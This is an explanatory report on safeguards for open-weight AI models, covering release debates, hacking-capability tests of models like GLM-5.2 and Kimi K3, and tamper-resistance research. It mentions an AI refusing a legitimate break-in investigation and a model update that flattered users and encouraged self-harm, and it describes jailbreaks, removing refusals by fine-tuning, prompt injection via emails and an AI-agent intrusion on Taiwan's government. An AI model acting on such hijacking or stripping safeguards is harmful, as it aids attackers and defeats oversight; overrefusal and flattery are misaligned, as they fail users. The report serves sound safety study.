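# Guardrails and community safety oversight for open-source AI

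## What is open AI development, and what would make it healthy?

Open AI development means building AI models and publishing them so that anyone can download, run, study and change them. Meta's Llama 2, DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 were all released this way. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed. They stay on their developers' servers, and people use them through a website or a programming interface (an API), where the developer can watch for abuse and cut off access. Closed models are still more capable, with a lead of six to twelve months according to estimates cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

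Once a developer has published a model, nobody can take it back. The argument over guardrails for open AI is therefore largely about what developers should do before release and who can still do anything useful afterward.

### Weights and fine-tuning

A model answers a question by putting it through a very long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations. During training, a program runs the model on an enormous number of examples and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Anyone with the finished weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

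They can also alter it. Fine-tuning means training the finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples, such as legal contracts or text in a language the developer neglected. Other techniques shrink the model so that it runs on cheaper machines, or merge several models into one. All of this costs far less than training a model from scratch. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the computing cost of training the Llama 2 series at around $6 million, which anyone who downloads the models avoids paying. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, at similarly low cost. Most of the difficulties with open models arise because the same technique works for both useful and harmful changes.

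### Open-weight and open-source

The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Under its Open Source AI Definition, people must be free to use a system for any purpose, and to study, modify and share it, without asking permission. So that people can exercise these freedoms, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. News reports tend to use "open source" more loosely, for any model that can be downloaded.

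The data themselves may stay private where the law forbids sharing them. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives medical records as the typical case. A hospital could not publish its patients' files, but it could describe them closely enough for another hospital to assemble a matching set. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or came with incompatible legal terms. The models that failed are open-weight models, which means the public can download the weights but may get little else.

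*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), a scheme with authors from the Linux Foundation, replaces the single pass mark with three classes. It separates completeness from openness, which the word "open" tends to blur. Completeness is how much of the development process the developer publishes, out of 17 possible components. Openness is whether the licences on those components leave people free to use them.

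| Class | What the developer publishes | What an outsider can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Model design, final weights, a technical report, test results, and short descriptions of the model and data | Use, modify and redistribute the model, but not confirm all of the developer's claims |
| II, Open Tooling | All of the above, plus the code for training, running and testing, and the test data | Check the developer's test results and debug the model |
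| I, Open Science | All of the above, plus the training data, the code that prepared them, a research paper and weights saved during training | Retrace the whole development of the model |

Neither scheme measures safety, and both can conflict with it by ruling out restrictions on use. White and colleagues do not classify BLOOM, a model from a large research collaboration, as "open" because its licence restricts what people may do with it. A developer whose licence bans harmful uses therefore cannot call the model open source. The Open Source Initiative treats responsible development as a separate issue, which is defensible, but it means that a model can fully meet the definition and still be dangerous.

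### What openness is good for

Of the benefits of open weights, outside scrutiny matters most for safety. With the weights, a researcher can study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, whereas an API returns only the answer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, that some research on interpretability (how a model works internally) is impossible without that access. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier (the level of the most capable models of the day). Open weights also remain available. Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed developers regularly retire their models, after which nobody can repeat experiments done on them.

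Some research requires more than a model's final weights. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study in which researchers added new information to the training data of Olmo, a model from the research institute Ai2, and observed the model memorising or forgetting it. They needed the full training data and copies of the weights saved during training, which most open-weight developers do not release.

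A more everyday benefit is local control of data, since a hospital or a bank can run an open model on its own machines and send nothing to an outside company. Tse and colleagues also point to uses in places without a reliable internet connection and in languages with too few speakers to interest a commercial developer.

Open release also promotes competition and spreads power. A small firm that builds on published weights does not depend on one supplier's prices or goodwill. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may say and do, whereas other people can change those limits in a model with open weights. Kapoor and colleagues qualify these benefits too, noting that open release does little about the concentrated market in chips and computing, and that open developers usually lack the records of user conversations that help closed developers improve their products.

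How much of this requires publishing the weights is debatable. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) suggests that developers could achieve part of it by other means, such as by giving auditors and researchers privileged access to a closed model. The paper acknowledges that these alternatives also have shortcomings. The most obvious is that the developer still chooses who gets access.

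### Why oversight is hard

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If it had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering it, but existing copies would have kept working. Some developers give up even the power to stop offering a model. Mistral, for example, published Mixtral through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control.

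The developer also cannot see what people do with the model. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where an open model may run: on the user's own machine, on rented general-purpose servers, or with a company that specialises in hosting models. Use on a private machine leaves no trace. Only the specialised host knows which models its customers are running, so a developer might arrange some monitoring with it.

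Fixes to an open model reach only the users who install them. A developer can publish a corrected version, but Seger and colleagues observe that nothing obliges users to switch, and that people who want to exploit a flaw have good reason to keep the old one. Careless users may also fail to update. When many products are built on the same few models, an unrepaired flaw in one model spreads to all the products that use it.

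Closed models have safety problems too. People trick them into misbehaving, and some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which customers can use to weaken safeguards. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024), a statement by eighteen experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, describes closed developers' monitoring as immature and opaque, which makes it hard to tell how often their theoretical safety advantage becomes a real one. Still, a closed developer that discovers a serious problem can switch the model off.

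### Who handles a model after release

Open AI development involves several roles. The developer trains a model and publishes its weights. An adapter fine-tunes it, shrinks it or merges it with other models, and may share the changed copy, known as a derivative model. A hosting site, such as Hugging Face, ModelScope or GitHub, stores the original and derivative models for download. A deployer builds a product or service on one of these models, and the user types in questions. One person can have several of these roles. For example, someone who runs a downloaded model at home is both deployer and user.

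The power to prevent harm is divided among the parties in this chain. The developer has most of it before release and little afterwards. A hosting site can remove a derivative model from its pages but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. Deployers can filter their service's inputs and outputs and see who uses it, but nobody in the chain oversees a person who runs a model at home. People who adapt a model may weaken its safeguards unintentionally, since Tse and colleagues report that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can have this effect.

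Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that the division of responsibility between developers and users was unclear and had no settled norms. Casper and colleagues add that the chain of developers and users often crosses national borders, and that any participant can introduce harmful behaviour that those further down the chain will struggle to trace.

### Marginal risk

A decision about releasing an open model should be based on marginal risk, which is the risk that the release adds to what already exists. Showing that a criminal could use the model proves little, because criminals can also use search engines, libraries and closed models. Kapoor and colleagues made marginal risk central to the debate with a six-step procedure for assessing it. The analyst names the threat and the people likely to carry it out, estimates how much of that risk exists without open models, lists the present defences,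 looks for evidence of what open models add, asks how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and sets out the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues tried their method on two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop and face-swapping programs had long made these possible, and one automated service had already produced over 100,000 such images of women. But open image models allowed people with no skill to generate pictures of a specific person, some of the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, and there were documented victims. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for the purpose, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no evidence of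 successful malicious use. This second judgment dates from early 2024 and depends on the assumption that defenders would keep better tools than attackers.

The same group checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. On their own, those studies could not show that open models had added to the danger, though they were not necessarily wrong.

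By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a broad consensus that marginal risk was the right measure, but the baseline is still open to dispute. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, set three comparisons in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024): with closed models, with other technologies, and with open models already in circulation. Under the third comparison, each new model could pass because it is only slightly more dangerous than its predecessor, even as the total risk rises a long way. The agency warned against that reading, saying that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another.

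It also argued that because researchers mostly study models that have already been released, evidence strong enough to justify withholding a model may arrive only after that model is public.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

People have argued over whether to release language models openly since the first ones that could write convincing paragraphs. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of four versions because it feared fake news and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reports that the company released the larger versions over the next nine months and found minimal evidence of misuse. Meanwhile, students had built and published a similar model. In November 2023 Seger and colleagues argued that some models of the near future would be too dangerous to open, at least at first. In July 2024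 the NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to keep watch. The dispute resumed in July 2026 over a much stronger model, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, unveiled it on 17 July, and *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reported that the company released the weights ten days later. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) quoted Dean Ball of OpenAI, who warned that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism". *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source models* (Feng, 2026) described an American argument over outright bans. OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting open models, while Anthropic declined, according to Caixin's *开闭源之争再起* (2026).

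### What "healthy" means

Open development is healthy if many parties keep releasing, studying and improving useful models, and the severe harm that openness adds stays within limits that decision-makers can justify. A ban on all releases would fail this test, and so would the widespread release of models that enable amateurs to acquire mass-casualty weapons.

People disagree about where the limits should be, and better measurement would settle only part of the disagreement. Bateman and colleagues describe release decisions as value judgements because they depend on how much risk and uncertainty the decision-maker will accept. Seger and colleagues give most weight to extreme, irreversible harms. Someone more afraid of a few companies or governments controlling the technology will accept more risk of misuse to prevent that. Tse and colleagues, whose framework is backed by an open-model developer,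 want warning thresholds set lower for open models than for equally capable closed ones, because fewer controls remain to catch a mistake after release.

Even the list of harms is in dispute. Bateman and colleagues mention warnings that open models make humans more likely to lose control of AI. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

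## How much danger do today's open models add?

The best evidence on how much danger open models add comes from cybersecurity, because testers can put a model in a practice network and see how far it gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

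### The gap in hacking ability

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, breaking a cipher or working out what software does without seeing its source code. The tasks had four levels of difficulty. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the hardest eight normally take a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the leading closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

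The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack by itself. In a range called The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best closed models at hacking. AISI gives these results less weight than those from the short tasks because it has fewer ranges. A stalled run is also hard to interpret, since the model may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

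The open models were much cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens (fragments of text) cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker can often afford to fail many times, and about seventy runs of this length with V4-Pro cost as much as one with Opus, but repetition helps only if the model has some chance of success.

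A lag in months can hide a wide gap in ability, because progress is uneven. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched models from before the jump. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also placed the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, but its scores show how far ahead the newest closed models were on practical work:

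| CAISI's test (scores in percent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Difficult hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting software tools in another programming language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
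| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 had almost caught up on science questions. Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, also rated its hacking ability higher than CAISI did. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), they found it on par with leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. ExploitBench instead gives the model a known flaw and scores how powerful an attack the model can build on it.

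### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

The two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before its weights became public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) recorded that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the attack in The Last Ones, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. On ExploitBench, it scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that the top US models averaged 76.2 percent. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

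UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone gave it initial access and told it to. Real networks are usually harder to attack than The Last Ones, a test network with no defenders, no penalty for triggering alarms, and a path its builders deliberately left for an attacker. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article about a later Z.ai model, cited the K3 results as a sign that fears about open models might exceed the threat.

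Moonshot's next model weakened that argument within months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compared K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, with Mythos 5, a closed model from June. The two performed comparably on three new ranges with stronger defences, and neither completed the hardest one. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first range as a small corporate network with real-time antivirus on every machine and the weaker login methods switched off. Faisal reports that K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts, at about $42 per successful run. AISI judged that the gap in months between open and closed models had "broadly held" while the hacking ability available to anyone had risen.

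Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than K3 on a hacking test, even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training to limit that skill. The removal lowered K3.1 Pro's score from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. K3 had scored 33 percent.

All these comparisons probably understate open models' capabilities slightly. AISI says it did not tune GLM-5.2 or V4-Pro for hacking, as a determined attacker could.

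### Refusals and hijacking

The institutes switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as the filters that screen requests, to measure the models' full abilities. The public gets closed models with those filters on, so the practical difference between open and closed models is larger than the difference in ability.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around refusals). But it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, which involved building working attacks with no stated malicious purpose. K3 did not refuse this kind of work either, and AISI got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

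The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the same test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The difference from CAISI's result on the 30 requests probably comes from the wording. A model can learn to recognise an openly criminal request, but much of the work in an attack looks the same as legitimate security testing.

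GLM-5.2 also refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks, which could serve either research or harm. CAISI found that it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI scored only willingness and detail, not correctness, so its result is evidence of weak safeguards but little evidence of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

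GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or document it reads. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks of this type, planted in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to devise new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open models but fewer than closed US ones. This resistance helps protect businesses that use the model, but it does not stop a criminal who runs a private copy and gives it orders directly.

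CAISI treats its results on refusals as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can remove its refusals entirely.

### Documented misuse

The best-known attack with open AI software, discovered by the Israeli AI firm Dream, hit Taiwan's government in July 2026. In four days, AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 accounts and extracted 2,500 personnel records, according to CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). Dream also found that the intruders moved into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies (Lagonsin, *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, 2026). Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents and said that the affected bodies had "handled" the incident, according to AsiaOne's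 *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026).

*The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the security company Tenable, explains how the attack worked. The operator combined two open-source agent programs, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, and added software that coordinated up to eight agents at once. The agents read login information that the government's portal exposed to the public and used it to find the systems behind the portal. They also followed a link in the portal's code to a website that hosted a guide to the national login system. Dream said the agents decided on their own to follow that link. The ministry was more cautious about the attack as a whole, calling it a "hybrid approach" that mixed AI agents with conventional hacking.

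Hermes Agent and OpenClaw are programs that connect a model to tools and keep it working on a task. They are not models themselves, and they can use closed models as well as open ones. The attack is therefore a confirmed misuse of open agent software, but not evidence that an open-weight model did the reasoning. If the hackers used a closed model, restrictions on open weights would have made no difference.

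Attackers have misused closed models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described a group that built an attack system around Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The system broke the operation into small technical tasks and handed them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic detected the campaign and closed the accounts involved before publishing the report.

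The public knows of that case because Anthropic could monitor its own service. The developer of an open model cannot monitor private copies, so a shortage of confirmed cases is weak evidence that open models are safe, especially since many people use them. By late 2025, open models handled about a third of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, according to figures in Liu, Yu and colleagues' *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

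Documented harm from open models is clearest in sexual images of real people. For language models, much of the public debate is about expected harm. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported, for instance, that leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June 2026 that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. The range results make that forecast more plausible, but they come from simulated networks rather than attacks on real ones.

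### Attack and defence in different fields

In cybersecurity, a tool that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders, who can then repair them before anyone exploits them. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in software including the Linux kernel. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that figure, and also that the hosting site Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after US models declined to help. Refusals that hinder attackers can therefore also hinder defenders.

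AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before open models with comparable abilities become available without the same safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues relied on a similar advantage in 2024 when they judged the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding to be low. The advantage still exists, but it helps only defenders who have access to the closed models and enough staff to act on what they find. Repairs also take time to distribute, and a hospital or small firm that installs one late remains exposed even if the software's maker released it quickly.

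Biology may favour the attacker much more. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a July 2026 statement that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case, such as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid vaccines. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers at once, whereas a vaccine must be developed, tested and manufactured, then given to people one by one. Defenders with the same AI model as the attacker could speed up the research, but they would still have to do much of the physical work.

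This is a strong argument about how much harm an attack could do, but it does not establish that any current open model makes one feasible. Amodei presents the imbalance as a worry and says that testing should settle such questions, including whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers, as supporters of open weights claim. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, although Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

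The public evidence on biology is thin. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested open and closed models on hazardous knowledge and on finding errors in laboratory procedures. It could not rule out that most of them belonged in its "yellow zone", the middle of three risk levels, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. It said a firmer claim would require a detailed study of who might attack and how. The paper's February 2026 edition updated the hacking tests but not the biological ones. Models have improved greatly since then, and GLM-5.2 nearly matches closed models on science questions, which suggests that open models no longer lag in factual knowledge. But the danger depends on whether a novice could carry out the laboratory work, which exam questions do not measure.

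Researchers have repeatedly measured how well models can hack, and some means of defence exist. The main uncertainty is how well test results carry over to real networks. For biology, the potential harm is much larger and the measurements are much poorer. A developer could reasonably accept a level of uncertainty about hacking that it would refuse to accept about biology.

### Who can run a large model

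The most capable open models are far too big for a personal computer. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights and takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the memory of the processors that do the calculations, and a good gaming card has perhaps 24 or 32 gigabytes. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, about half the size, on NVIDIA data-centre processors. One type it used, the H200, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so even the compressed weights would fill more than five H200s.

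Moonshot's models are larger still. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and K3.1 Pro is built on the same base. NVIDIA's *kimi k3* page lists the company's Blackwell processors as the supported hardware for K3.

These hardware requirements stop most people from running a leading model at home, but they can still use one through a hosting company. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers, and a customer who pays by the token needs no special hardware. Almost any criminal could afford AISI's price of $46 for a very long run. The requirements do push people towards companies that might notice them, though only the specialised hosts are well placed to do so. A government or a well-funded criminal group can avoid these companies by buying its own machines.

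Hardware requirements therefore offer more protection against a lone amateur who wants privacy than against an organised attacker. Even against the amateur, the protection may be temporary. Removing a large model's refusals takes expensive equipment, but once one group has done it and published the altered copy, other people need only enough computing power to run it.

### Small steps from one model to the next

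The hacking tests give a numerical example of the NTIA's worry that small additions can build up to a large total risk. When Kimi K3's weights came out in July 2026, the obvious comparison was GLM-5.2, then about six weeks old. K3 got six steps further on average in The Last Ones and scored eight points higher on ExploitBench. Someone could fairly have called that a modest addition, particularly as K3 was well behind the closed models already on sale.

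A comparison over a longer period gives a different answer. In November 2025 the strongest Chinese open model was Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI found to be behind the leading US models. A year later anyone could download K3.1 Pro, which was about as good at hacking as a leading closed model from June 2026. By AISI's estimates, an open model from September 2025 was six to ten months behind, or about as good at hacking as closed models from between November 2024 and March 2025. In the 14 months to November 2026, the hacking ability available to everyone therefore advanced by roughly 15 to 19 months of closed-model progress, which included the exceptional jump of April 2026.

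The change shows in the kind of work open models can do. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that both open and closed models solved easy and moderately difficult hacking puzzles, but consistently failed those that needed long planning and rarely recovered from their own mistakes. By July, K3 could occasionally complete a 32-step attack, and by December, K3.1 Pro had broken into a simulated network with working antivirus software.

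Developers can reasonably reply that if Moonshot had withheld K3.1 Pro, another company might soon have published something similar. Z.ai had already announced a strong hacking model, GLM-5.3, in August. This lowers the marginal risk of any one company's release, but if every company reasons this way, nobody is responsible for the total increase in risk. A fairer assessment would compare a new model both with its immediate predecessors and with the models that could be downloaded on a fixed earlier date, such as a year before. The first comparison estimates the effect of a single release, and defenders can use the second to see how much the threat has grown since they last prepared for it.

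## Which safeguards survive when anyone can change the model?

Developers can put filters around a model, train it to refuse certain requests, try to erase knowledge it has learned, or keep that knowledge out of the training data. Once the weights are public, the safeguards that developers add last are usually the easiest to remove. Filtering the training data has held up best in published tests, but the most thorough of those tests used small models and covered only biology.

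No known safeguard is permanent. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a developer can only hope to make the work burdensome. Researchers usually measure that burden in fine-tuning steps, each of which runs the model on a small batch of examples and slightly adjusts its weights. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it survives many steps chosen by someone who wants to break it.

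Making safeguards harder to remove is useful only up to a point. If removing them costs a large fraction of what the original training cost, an attacker could train a new model without safeguards instead.

### Filters and refusals

Closed services usually put filters around the model. These are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that block dangerous requests before they reach the main model or dangerous answers before they reach the user. An open-weight developer can publish filters too, and they help honest deployers, such as a company that wants to protect pupils who use its tutoring service. But someone who runs the model privately can leave the filters out.

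Refusals are built into the model itself. After the main training, the developer fine-tunes the model to decline dangerous requests, which changes how it responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain and come back quickly with a little more training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reports that refusals break down after a handful of fine-tuning steps. Many users don't even need to do that, because others have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues.

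Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, as Qi and other researchers reported in 2023, so the original developer's safety test results may no longer apply to an adapted model. Attackers can use this effect to weaken a safeguard without finding dangerous text to train on.

The value of refusals depends on whom the developer wants to stop. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) distinguishes between preventing an average user from removing a safeguard by accident and preventing any adversary from removing it on purpose. Refusals help somewhat with the first goal, since many people run a model exactly as they downloaded it. The second goal is the one that matters for mass-casualty weapons, because even one success is unacceptable, and refusals contribute almost nothing to it.

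### Erasing knowledge from a finished model

People can undo a model's refusals, but this would matter less if the model did not know how to do dangerous things. Unlearning methods try to remove such knowledge after training. One of them, circuit breaking, alters the model so that dangerous text produces scrambled internal signals while ordinary text produces the same signals as before.

Unlearning tends to hide knowledge more than remove it. Qi and colleagues found that models often still held information they had supposedly unlearned, in an easily recoverable form. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have consistently undone the best unlearning and safety fine-tuning methods within dozens of steps.

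Tamper-resistant training tries to fix this by rehearsing the attack in advance. Tamirisa and colleagues developed an early method of this kind for large language models, called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). It works as follows:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning.
2. A program plays the attacker. It takes the current model and fine-tunes it on dangerous material for several steps.
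3. The program measures how much of the dangerous skill the tampered version has regained.
4. It goes back to the untampered model and adjusts the weights so that the same attack would regain less.
5. It also penalises any change in how the model handles harmless text.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 hundreds of times with different simulated attacks.

Written as a formula, the training looks for weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

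λ₁ · E[D(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, D scores how much of the dangerous skill has come back, and E is the average over many attacks. R measures damage to ordinary abilities by combining the model's errors on harmless text with how far its internal signals have moved from where they started. The two λ values set how much each part counts. Without R, the program could minimise the sum by filling the model with random numbers, which would make it very hard to exploit but also useless.

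The choice of D made a large difference. For dangerous knowledge, TAR trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word of a dangerous text, even after an attack. With that goal, the simulated attacker eventually failed to make progress at any point in its training run. An obvious alternative is to make the attacker's errors as large as possible, but models trained that way disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker then quickly recovered.

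Tamirisa and colleagues tested the finished models against up to 26 attacks, including some not used in training, and reported that the safeguards held for hundreds of fine-tuning steps. They claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps in a version of the work that Qi and colleagues examined.

Qi and colleagues then repeated the tests of TAR and of a second defence, RepNoise, with small variations. Running the same attack five times, with only the random order of the training examples changed, was enough for some attacks to succeed against each defence. Slightly changing the wording around the test questions could also alter the result. In the worst runs against RepNoise, the model became almost as harmful as one without the defence.

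Qi and colleagues accept that tamper-resistant training may make attacks harder in some cases, but these results show that a developer's own tests are weak evidence of durability. The developer has to stop every possible attack but tests only a few, and TAR is trained against some of the same kinds of attack that its developers later use to test it. Qi and colleagues suggest making narrower claims, like the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

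Casper and colleagues found the same discrepancy across the field. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps. Part of the difference arises because the developers count examples while the other researchers count steps, each of which uses a batch of examples. With 16 examples per batch, 10,000 examples amount to 625 steps. The defences that last longer also tend to make the model noticeably less knowledgeable and fluent.

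Better measurement would make the claims easier to compare. *TamperTest* describes a testing framework that tracks a model's safety and general ability throughout an attack, rather than only before and after, and summarizes the results in a single score. A safeguard that fails gradually and one that fails immediately may look identical at the end of a long attack, but the first takes more effort to remove.

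### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Data filtering removes dangerous documents from that collection so that the model never learns what they contain, and later training doesn't have to suppress or remove that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper by researchers at EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, is the most detailed public test of the idea.

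O'Brien and colleagues designed a filter with two stages, because carefully examining hundreds of millions of documents would be slow and expensive. The first stage is a simple word search for specialist terms, which a language model extracted from about 24,000 biology papers relevant to weapons. More than 90 percent of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The second stage is a small AI classifier that judges what the remaining documents are about. It can tell, for example, that an article containing the word "pathogen" is a school biology lesson. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model.

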